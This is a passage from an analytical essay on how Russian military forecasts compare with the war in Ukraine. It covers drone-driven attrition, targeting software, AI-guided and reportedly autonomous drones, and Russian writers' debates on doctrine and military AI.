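Russia adapted by sending small groups to slip between Ukrainian positions, which worked for a while. Russia occupied 31 to 34 percent more territory in 2025 than in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press. But a few soldiers on foot cannot exploit a gap as an armoured force can, and the gains did not last. Ukrainian drone operators say that groups moving on foot lose fourteen of every fifteen soldiers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. The operators have reason to exaggerate,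 and they cannot count soldiers they never saw. But Russian military bloggers, who do not want to make Ukraine look good, estimate that Russian soldiers survive only 20 to 35 minutes on parts of the front, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*.

Bad weather gives a rough test of how much drone strikes depend on crews being able to see their targets. Ukraine's drone branch publishes a count of the Russian soldiers it hits, which exceeded 20,000 in November 2026 (Militarnyi, *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026*, 2026). *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the daily count fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November, when Russia attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. An attack normally exposes more soldiers, so the count should have risen if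 the crews could see as well as the day before. However, this evidence covers only one day and relies on the crews' own counts.

The evidence suggests that drones made an already static front much harder to get moving again, but they did not freeze it by themselves. According to IStories, the line had settled by the autumn of 2023, when artillery was still the main cause of death. Ukraine's offensive that summer failed against defences about 30 kilometres deep. Its brigades were inexperienced, it lacked surprise, and Russia was stronger in the air. Shortages of troops and ammunition also slowed both armies.

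Front lines have persisted in Ukraine, which is close to the opposite of what the forecasters expected. Gareyev thought in 2017 that coherent fronts would disappear, and Chekinov and Bogdanov had been struck by the lack of dividing lines in the Gulf War. They knew that armies would soon find and hit targets faster and from further away, but they wrongly inferred the effect from a one-sided war. The American-led coalition could see and strike the Iraqi army, which could do little in return, so better reconnaissance led to rapid movement. In Ukraine both sides can see and strike, so whichever side moves first exposes itself to attack.

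The forecasters treated robots as the equipment of an advanced state and did not foresee that a weapon costing a few hundred dollars would spread to both armies within months. Their defenders can reply that the 2013 scenario assumed overwhelming technical superiority, which Russia lacked, but the spread of such cheap weapons makes that superiority much harder to achieve.

The forecast sequence of strikes first and ground troops afterwards might still work on a smaller scale. In late 2025 and January 2026 Russia stepped up drone attacks on Ukrainian supply routes, probably to weaken the front before its spring and summer offensive, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russian forces then lost the use of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, and had to look for a substitute. The offensive gained little. The Strategist describes Ukraine now using mid-range drones against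 Russian supplies in much the same way. If either army managed to cut off a long stretch of front, movement could return. So far, events better fit the Latvian service's judgement that drones make the fighting more dynamic locally but reduce the chance of a strategic breakthrough.

### An army that had to improvise

The Russian army was not ready for the weapons its theorists had described. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that in 2022 the army had no structured training for drone crews, supplies were erratic, and many commanders were slow to adapt. This finding covers the armed forces as a whole and does not show what the Center had advised.

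Volunteers filled much of the gap. Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022, opened training centers in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and has trained thousands of people. In August 2024 the Defense Ministry set up Rubicon, partly on this model, as both an elite drone unit and a training center. Its crews attack Ukrainian drones and the antennas, satellite terminals and supply lines that Ukrainian drone teams depend on. In December 2024 the defense minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a separate branch with the same name as Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Russia formally established it in 2025, with Rubicon as its leading formation.

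Kronshtadt, a large drone maker that depends on state contracts, had promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, an idea close to the war of robots in the forecasts. CSIS found no evidence that any such swarm had reached the front, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. By contrast, volunteers working in garages developed Molniya, a crude attack drone that initially cost about $300, and the state paid for mass production once it had proved itself. In September 2025 Russian forces launched about 2,200 of one version of Molniya, compared with about 400 Lancets, an established Russian attack drone that costs around $50,000.

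### Handing out targets in real time

Ukraine has come closest to the single targeting system described in the 2015 forecast. Its Delta system, in development since 2016, shows the positions of both sides on a shared map. The Insider's *General AI* describes its main parts: one collects drone video and analyses it with AI, another distributes targets among neighbouring units, and a third tracks what drone crews are doing. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, said that Delta connects all of Ukraine's drones, sensors and strike weapons, but he was praising it as a visitor, not measuring its coverage. Delta also doesn't do everything, since Ukraine uses software from the American company Palantir to combine satellite and other data.

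Russia's most successful software, Glaz/Groza, has a narrower purpose. A drone operator marks a target on the screen, and the program calculates the target's position and the firing data, which it sends to a gun crew. After the first shot, the operator marks where the shell landed and the program corrects the aim. CSIS reports that this has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Drone and artillery units were using the software widely by August 2025. One person finds the target and others decide to fire, so most of the gain comes from automated calculation and communication rather than from AI.

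Russia's larger system, Svod, is still unproven. It is meant to give tactical units a common picture of the battlefield. Belousov announced it in August 2025, with field trials due that autumn. An earlier system with a similar purpose failed because of unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. In early 2025 Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in managing drones.

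The 2015 forecast was therefore right about speed and partly right about integration. But it predicted that the attacker would have the system, and in this war the defender built the better one. Neither army publishes its missed or mistaken targets, so Russian and Ukrainian descriptions of their software reveal little about how often it fails.

### Finishing an attack without the pilot

Jamming created the demand for autonomy. As both armies learned to break the radio link between pilot and drone, fewer attacks succeeded. Some drones now use a trailing fibre-optic cable in place of the radio link, and others can finish the attack on their own after a pilot has chosen the target.

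The New York Times describes a 2025 attack near the village of Borysivka. After Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones sent at a building, a Ukrainian pilot aimed a Bumblebee at it and handed control to the drone. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall. It is unknown whether it harmed anyone inside. The newspaper's reporter also watched a test in which a drone repeatedly chased a moving car, though in daylight, on open ground and with no other vehicles nearby. Bigun's company had delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules to Ukrainian units by the end of 2025, but this figure does not measure how many attacks succeeded.

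The Decoder, citing CSIS interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, reports that such guidance raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in high figures, and a Ukrainian captain told The New York Times that AI weapons tend to be "brittle" and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Both accounts may be right, because many pilots are not highly skilled and jamming defeats even those who are.

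Russia's Molniya drone has the same basic ability. Once the operator has locked on to a target, the drone keeps following it if the link fails, but it does not recognise what kind of object it is following. CSIS reports that all versions in mass production have this function. Claims about Lancet are less certain. Its maker says it has hit fast Ukrainian drone boats, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a person had probably steered the final approach.

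Assessments of this technology go out of date quickly. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. A year later Trench Art reported that AI guidance had become widespread on FPV drones in 2025 and on mid-range drones in 2026. New jammers, decoys or interceptors could make the published hit rates obsolete just as quickly.

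### Weapons that may choose their own targets

The best-documented candidate for a fully autonomous Russian weapon is a drone called V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence first published details in June 2025, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated them with caution because they came from one side of the war. In 2026, CSIS concluded that Russia had probably fielded such a weapon.

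Its strongest evidence comes from V2U drones that Ukraine recovered. Those recovered in June and July 2025 contained a modem, but those from October and November had no means of communicating with an operator, so nobody could have guided them after launch. Their software could reportedly recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. This does not quite prove that they selected targets in combat, since a drone without a link can also fly to a location chosen beforehand.

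The evidence from the V2U drones' behaviour is weaker. CSIS cites an incident in May 2025 in which seven of them left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But drones recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by wing markings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

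Reports conflict on whether Ukraine uses weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Officially, it does not. According to The Insider, the Hornet normally proposes targets for its operator to confirm, but if it loses contact, it picks a target itself and attacks. If so, Ukraine already uses thousands of such weapons. Rozouvan's source said that most Hornet strikes used "AI guidance and targeting", which could cover either mode. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026) reports that AI's part in the decision to strike could not be established, and Perennial Autonomy declined to comment. Janes' source close to the company said that it does not support fully autonomous target selection.

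Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, ten drones cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this. Gerald Mako points out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that such weapons may leave no video feed or operator's log, so investigators have little to check.

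Some analysts reject all these cases. Adam Ropelewski, writing in Modern War Institute's *The Modern War Journal* (2026), sees no evidence that any country has used an AI weapon without a human in the loop. The news reports he cites date from 2024 and 2025, before CSIS published its findings on the V2U without a modem. Wrecks will probably remain the best evidence, but a drone that hits its target usually destroys itself, so investigators mostly see the ones that failed. Ukrainian officials also decide which findings to release.

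## What Russian military writers concluded, and what the forecasts are good for

Most Russian military writers think the war has confirmed what they believed before it, according to a study by Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez that the American research organisation CNA published in August 2025. The study draws mainly on the leading military journals, including *Military Thought*, but also on think-tank studies, newspapers and official doctrine. Its findings concern Russian military thinkers in general, not the Center.

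### Sound concepts, badly applied

Russian military writers admit that the army could not break through with tanks and motorised infantry, that the Black Sea Fleet lost control of the sea, and that the air force never controlled the sky over Ukraine. They blame poor planning, poor application of sound concepts, and Western support on a scale that nobody in Moscow had foreseen. Their remedies are mostly technical: artificial intelligence, better uncrewed systems and new tactics. Petersen and colleagues call this "a peculiar mixture of confirmation bias and technological fetishism".

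In the debate about land warfare, for example, Russian military writers say that sensors and precise fire have made the battlefield "transparent", so that the enemy finds and hits any large formation at once. They want a larger army and better ways of suppressing the enemy's sensors and strike weapons to make manoeuvre possible again, rather than concluding that rapid breakthroughs are no longer possible for now. They still regard long-range precision strikes as potentially war-winning and expect the initial period of war to be decisive, and they have not embraced attrition.

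Russian articles from 2022 and 2024 keep even the order of events from 2013. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, cite them for the idea that information superiority, won before the war or in its initial period, leads to air superiority, after which ground forces are free to eliminate any remaining resistance.

The writers have a point about the opening weeks. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025) also judges that Russia's army did not at first fight as it had intended, much as McDermott and Bartles argued in 2022. But bad planning in February 2022 cannot explain the years that followed. Gerasimov has commanded the war himself since January 2023, with mobilised troops and plenty of time to plan, and his forces have still not made a large breakthrough. Western support was also foreseeable, since Khodarenok predicted it three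 weeks before the invasion.

Some of the agreement in the journals may reflect caution rather than confirmation bias, because officers may not publish what they believe. Russia harshly punishes criticism of its army, and the Institute for the Study of War expects officers who reported good news and did not challenge their superiors to shape the official lessons of the war.

There is at least one exception. In a 2025 article in *Military Thought*, which Puranen and Kukkola cite, V. V. Trushin described the war as a "watershed" that went against earlier theoretical assumptions. He appears to be Colonel General Vasily Trushin, who chairs the Military Scientific Committee, the body that oversees Russian military research.

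### An army that changed more than its theory

The Institute for the Study of War found a "rapid and comprehensive transformation" in how Russian units are organised and how they fight. After heavy losses, the army gave up the battalion tactical groups it had invaded with, which were small formations of infantry, armour and artillery. It turned field armies into static headquarters, each responsible for a fixed stretch of front. By early 2025 it had probably also spread a standard method of attack, modelled on the capture of the town of Avdiivka a year earlier. Troops look for weak points where two Ukrainian units meet, cut the supply routes behind those points, and slowly surround a town until the defenders withdraw. The institute thinks the army has become so specialised in positional war that it probably cannot currently manoeuvre on a large scale.

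The Swedish report *Russia's Way of War* (SCEEUS, 2025) also finds fundamental changes in organisation. It attributes them to the gap between the actual war and the "future war" that Russians had derived from the American campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan. One side had far better technology in those campaigns, whereas the two armies in Ukraine are roughly equal.

Andrew Monaghan, a specialist on Russian strategy, sees much less change. In *Moscow's views of the war of tomorrow* (2026), a paper for the NATO Defense College, he describes Russia's adaptations as tactical rather than strategic and notes that formal doctrine has stayed the same.

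Much of this disagreement arises because Petersen and colleagues studied what Russians write, while the Institute for the Study of War studied what the Russian army does. An army can fight a positional war while its theorists plan for a different kind of war. The institute expects Russia to try to rebuild a force capable of mechanised manoeuvre, because Russian officers never wanted a positional war and do not want another.

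The studies differ on whether the changes extend above the tactical level. A Russian directive of February 2025 made the wartime groups of forces into directorates of the General Staff and reduced the military districts to administrative bodies, which is more than a tactical adaptation. But the institute adds that this command structure largely matches what pre-war doctrine intended for a large war, so the directive does not refute Monaghan's view that doctrine is unchanged. The Avdiivka method is harder to explain as purely tactical because it coordinates whole operations. Most likely, Russian commanders have developed a way of running operations that the theorists do not want to adopt as doctrine.

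The evidence is also somewhat mixed on how long Russia expects its next war to last. Petersen and colleagues find theorists pushing for rapid ground operations, while Monaghan finds the state preparing for full mobilisation and rebuilding large ground formations. Both may be right if Russia hopes for a short war but is preparing for a long one. Preparing for mobilisation would still clearly break with the Center's 2019 outline, in which leading states give up massed manpower.

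The expected enemy has hardly changed. Before the invasion, Wawrzeniuk and Göransson found broad agreement among Russian authors that Western attempts to hold Russia back would trigger the next war. CSIS's *In the Shadow of Ukraine*, written after the invasion, found that Russian military thinkers still saw the United States as the main enemy. In Monaghan's 2026 account, the core scenario is an American-led "21st century blitzkrieg", with waves of missile strikes coordinated with highly mobile forces. This is close to the war that Chekinov and Bogdanov described in 2013. Russian forecasters have focused for decades on a war started by the West, although Russia started the largest war its army has fought in that time.

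### What Russian authors expect from AI

Puranen and Kukkola collected Russian articles on military AI published between January 2014 and October 2024 and identified seven shared assumptions. The Russian writers expect AI to speed up command, fill the battlefield with robots, and give Russia a relatively cheap way to counter richer opponents. They also think it will determine which side has information superiority, greatly increase military power, and affect nuclear deterrence. They regard a national AI industry as part of Russia's sovereignty as a great power.

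Some of these claims are specific enough to check. Several authors wrote that AI might make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. If the hit rates that soldiers and manufacturers reported to CSIS are right, AI guidance makes FPV drones roughly five times as likely to hit their targets, though that is only one task. Other authors thought autonomous combat robots would take 10 to 15 years to develop. That forecast was too cautious, at least for aircraft, if CSIS is right that Russia has already fielded the V2U as an autonomous weapon.

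The idea that AI will shorten wars has fared worse. It has not come true in Ukraine, where both sides have AI. Puranen and Kukkola trace the idea to a Russian volume of 2001, so it predates Chekinov and Bogdanov's forecasts.

Russian theorists are more conservative about AI than Chinese ones. Chinese theorists expect it to transform how armies are organised and imagine commanders and machines thinking together. Russian theorists mostly treat it as a way to improve existing systems and hardly discuss its effects on military organisation. Yet Russia set up a separate drone branch during the war, another case in which practice changed before theory did.

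Trushin was cautious about AI in February 2026. He told the Defence Ministry's newspaper that commanders can no longer keep up with the pace of war without technological support, TASS's *AI to ensure military superiority for army* reported. But he called AI "an operator's assistant, not a decision maker", and he still counted troop numbers among the things that decide wars.

The study combines eight years of articles from before the invasion with less than three years of articles from after it, so it cannot show how much the war changed anyone's mind. Its description of AI in Ukraine as "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" was already out of date when the study appeared in December 2025, because AI guidance had spread to many FPV drones by then.

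### Very little from the Center itself

Very few open publications since 2022 can be tied to the Center. The clearest example is *Transformation of the Contents of War*, an article by Serzhantov, Smolovyi and Terent'ev in the sixth issue of *Military Thought* for 2022. Smolovyi headed the Center in January 2020, but it is unclear whether he still did when the article appeared.

Puranen and Kukkola cite the article for two groups of claims. The first is that AI can make decisions under great uncertainty, with incomplete information and in fast-changing situations, and can decisively improve situational awareness, command and the effectiveness of fire. The second is that AI changes how armies handle command, air defence and electronic warfare, and how states use armed and non-military force. Both times they also cite other authors, so some of these claims may not be in the article.

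The article's date matters more than its wording because its authors had at most a few months of fighting to learn from, and probably less. It therefore cannot show what the Center concluded about mobilisation, the static front or the spread of cheap drones, and no known later article by the Center's staff does.

Other parts of the General Staff have been more vocal. Charter 97's *Russian GS Academy Chief Calls To Be Ready For Big War In Europe* reports that Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy, wrote in *Military Thought* that the fighting in Ukraine might grow into a large-scale European war. He and Trushin are senior figures close to the Center, but neither speaks for it.

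### What a forecast is for

Clint Reach, an analyst at the American think tank RAND, led a study of Russian military forecasting in 2019 and 2020. In a mid-2022 New Kontinent essay, *The Rise of the Rest*, he argues that the value of such forecasts lies in showing which futures a state wants and which it fears, and so how it may behave, rather than in their accuracy.

Reach bases this on how Russians build a forecast. They start with who leads the world, how globalisation develops and who has access to technology, then add projections of weapons and forces. They use these to estimate how likely a great-power war is, where it would happen and what it would look like, given Russia's ability to deter it. One Russian forecast from 2018 estimated that US military potential in 2040 would be 60 percent greater than Russia's if the United States still dominated the world, but only 20 percent greater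 if a non-Western bloc had risen to balance it. Nobody can check these numbers yet. Moscow clearly prefers the second future, and Reach sees the invasion of Ukraine as an attempt to bring it about.

Reach's argument works less well for Chekinov and Bogdanov. *How Russia Does Foresight* (Monaghan, 2021) explains that Russian military science distinguishes *prognozirovanie* (forecasting) from *predvidenie* (foresight). *Prognozirovanie* estimates how military-political conditions will develop over five years, ten years or longer. *Predvidenie* concerns how military theory and practice will change, down to the tactical level. Reach's examples are mostly about the world order and so belong to *prognozirovanie*. The articles on new-generation war are mainly *predvidenie*, because they describe how armies will fight, and an army needs to get that right.

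The articles reveal a fear of an American-style campaign of strikes against Russia. But they were a poor guide to Russian behaviour, because when Russia invaded, it did not follow the sequence they described.

Monaghan is more worried about the quality of the forecasts. He warns that Russian scenario thinking, like Western thinking, can be limited to "simple linear extrapolation of current trends" and to the outcomes that politicians prefer. He also cites poor modelling, too few specialists in the Defence Ministry, and badly coordinated methods. The forecast of a month-long war, modelled on the Gulf War, fits his warning. A short war was also convenient to predict, and according to Thomas, one of the two inputs to Russian forecasting is the direction that Putin gives the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

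The Center is supposed to help the General Staff decide what forces to build, so errors in its forecasts have serious consequences. A staff that expects a month of strikes and a quick finish has little reason to stockpile missiles for years of war or to keep large trained reserves. By mid-2022, Reach reported that Russia had run down its long-range conventional missiles and might need years to replace them. The Institute for the Study of War argues that invading with more than a hundred battalion tactical groups, instead of mobilising full brigades and regiments, left Russia with a damaged force structure well into 2023 and even 2024. CSDS (2025), a policy brief from Brussels, adds that these units had neither the manpower nor the training for intense fighting at short notice. It says the Russian military had adopted Western concepts under the label of "new generation warfare" without properly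 absorbing them.

The Center's writers were not responsible for all of this. Russia abandoned mass mobilisation in its 2008 reform, two years before the first of the Chekinov and Bogdanov articles, so they can at most have lent intellectual support to a decision already made. Puranen and Kukkola point out that military scientists' debates do not entirely match how the armed forces prepare for war. Russia had the smaller army that suited a short, high-technology war, but it never fully developed the precision-strike forces that the theory required, partly because it lacked the money and the research capacity.

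Foresight in Russian military science is also meant to make a conservative institution understand that the next war will differ from the last. Chekinov and Bogdanov had little success at this, since the army was unprepared for drones in 2022 even though their forecast about robots was accurate.

### Western analysts expected a quick war too

The Jamestown Foundation's *How to Evaluate the Modernized Russian Military’s Performance in Ukraine* notes that Western intelligence services also thought Russia could take Kyiv within days. They made this mistake without ever having accepted Russian military theory, which weakens the case that the theory misled the planners.

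The two errors are not equally excusable. Western analysts were judging a foreign army from outside, while the General Staff could inspect its own units and knew which were below strength. But Western services were estimating the outcome of a particular war, with Russian troops already on the border. Chekinov and Bogdanov were writing years earlier about war in general, and never forecast a quick Russian victory over Ukraine.

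Analysts still disagree about why the Russian army did so badly. The Jamestown Foundation notes that it is hard to separate the army's ineptitude from failures of intelligence and high-level planning. In a seminar volume by Forsström, Kalliomaa and colleagues (2024), Bettina Renz, a scholar of the Russian military, discusses the debate over whether civil-military relations explain the failure. If the relationship between Putin and his generals was a large part of the problem, neither Washington nor Moscow could have discovered it by counting tanks and missiles.

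Western forecasters may now be underestimating the Russian army. The Institute for the Study of War warns against assuming that an army that can barely advance in Ukraine is no threat to NATO, because few NATO armies could defend themselves as well as the Ukrainians do. Petersen and colleagues think that a Russian force much like that of 2025 could win a limited war in a region such as the Baltic five years on. Forecasters who treat Ukraine as the model for every future war would repeat the mistake of Chekinov and Bogdanov, who treated the Gulf War that way.

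### What stays classified

The Center's most important work is probably secret. According to CEPA, General Staff units including the Center probably helped develop the nuclear doctrines of 2020 and 2024, but outsiders see only the published texts, not the studies behind them.

The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine claims some knowledge of the secret forecasts. Its deputy head, Vadym Skibitskyi, said in March 2025 that Moscow had projected 15 possible military conflicts up to 2045, six of them involving Northern Europe, according to the agency's *Aggression Against Ukraine Has Been Ongoing* (2025). The Odessa Journal reports that he also said a Russian forecast for 2026 to 2035 contains four scenarios for the world order, including absolute American leadership.

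Such a document is plausible, because Monaghan describes an earlier official forecast, to 2035, that also had four scenarios for world affairs. But Ukraine has an obvious interest in alarming its European allies, it has not published the document, and Skibitskyi did not link the document to the Center. Military planners also write scenarios for wars they neither want nor expect, so the number 15 is weak evidence of Russian intentions.

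Published articles may also lag behind the General Staff's thinking. Vasily Burenok, a leading Russian theorist of military AI, relied on open sources for his 2024 analysis of weapons in the war, *О перспективах развития вооружения, военной и специальной техники*. Officers with access to combat reports can produce better analyses, but they cannot publish them. Trushin said in 2026 that military scientists' scenarios and models of future war were already "significantly different" because of high-technology weapons. If that is true, the unpublished forecasts have changed more than Petersen and colleagues could see in the journals. But Trushin was speaking on Russian Science Day as the official in charge of that research, and he gave no details.

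The army's preparations give some indication of what its planners believed. Russia invaded in early 2022 without mobilising or bringing its brigades up to full strength. It would probably have done at least one of these if the General Staff had expected a long war and persuaded the leadership. Either the General Staff had no such forecast, or it had one and the people who decided on the war did not act on it.
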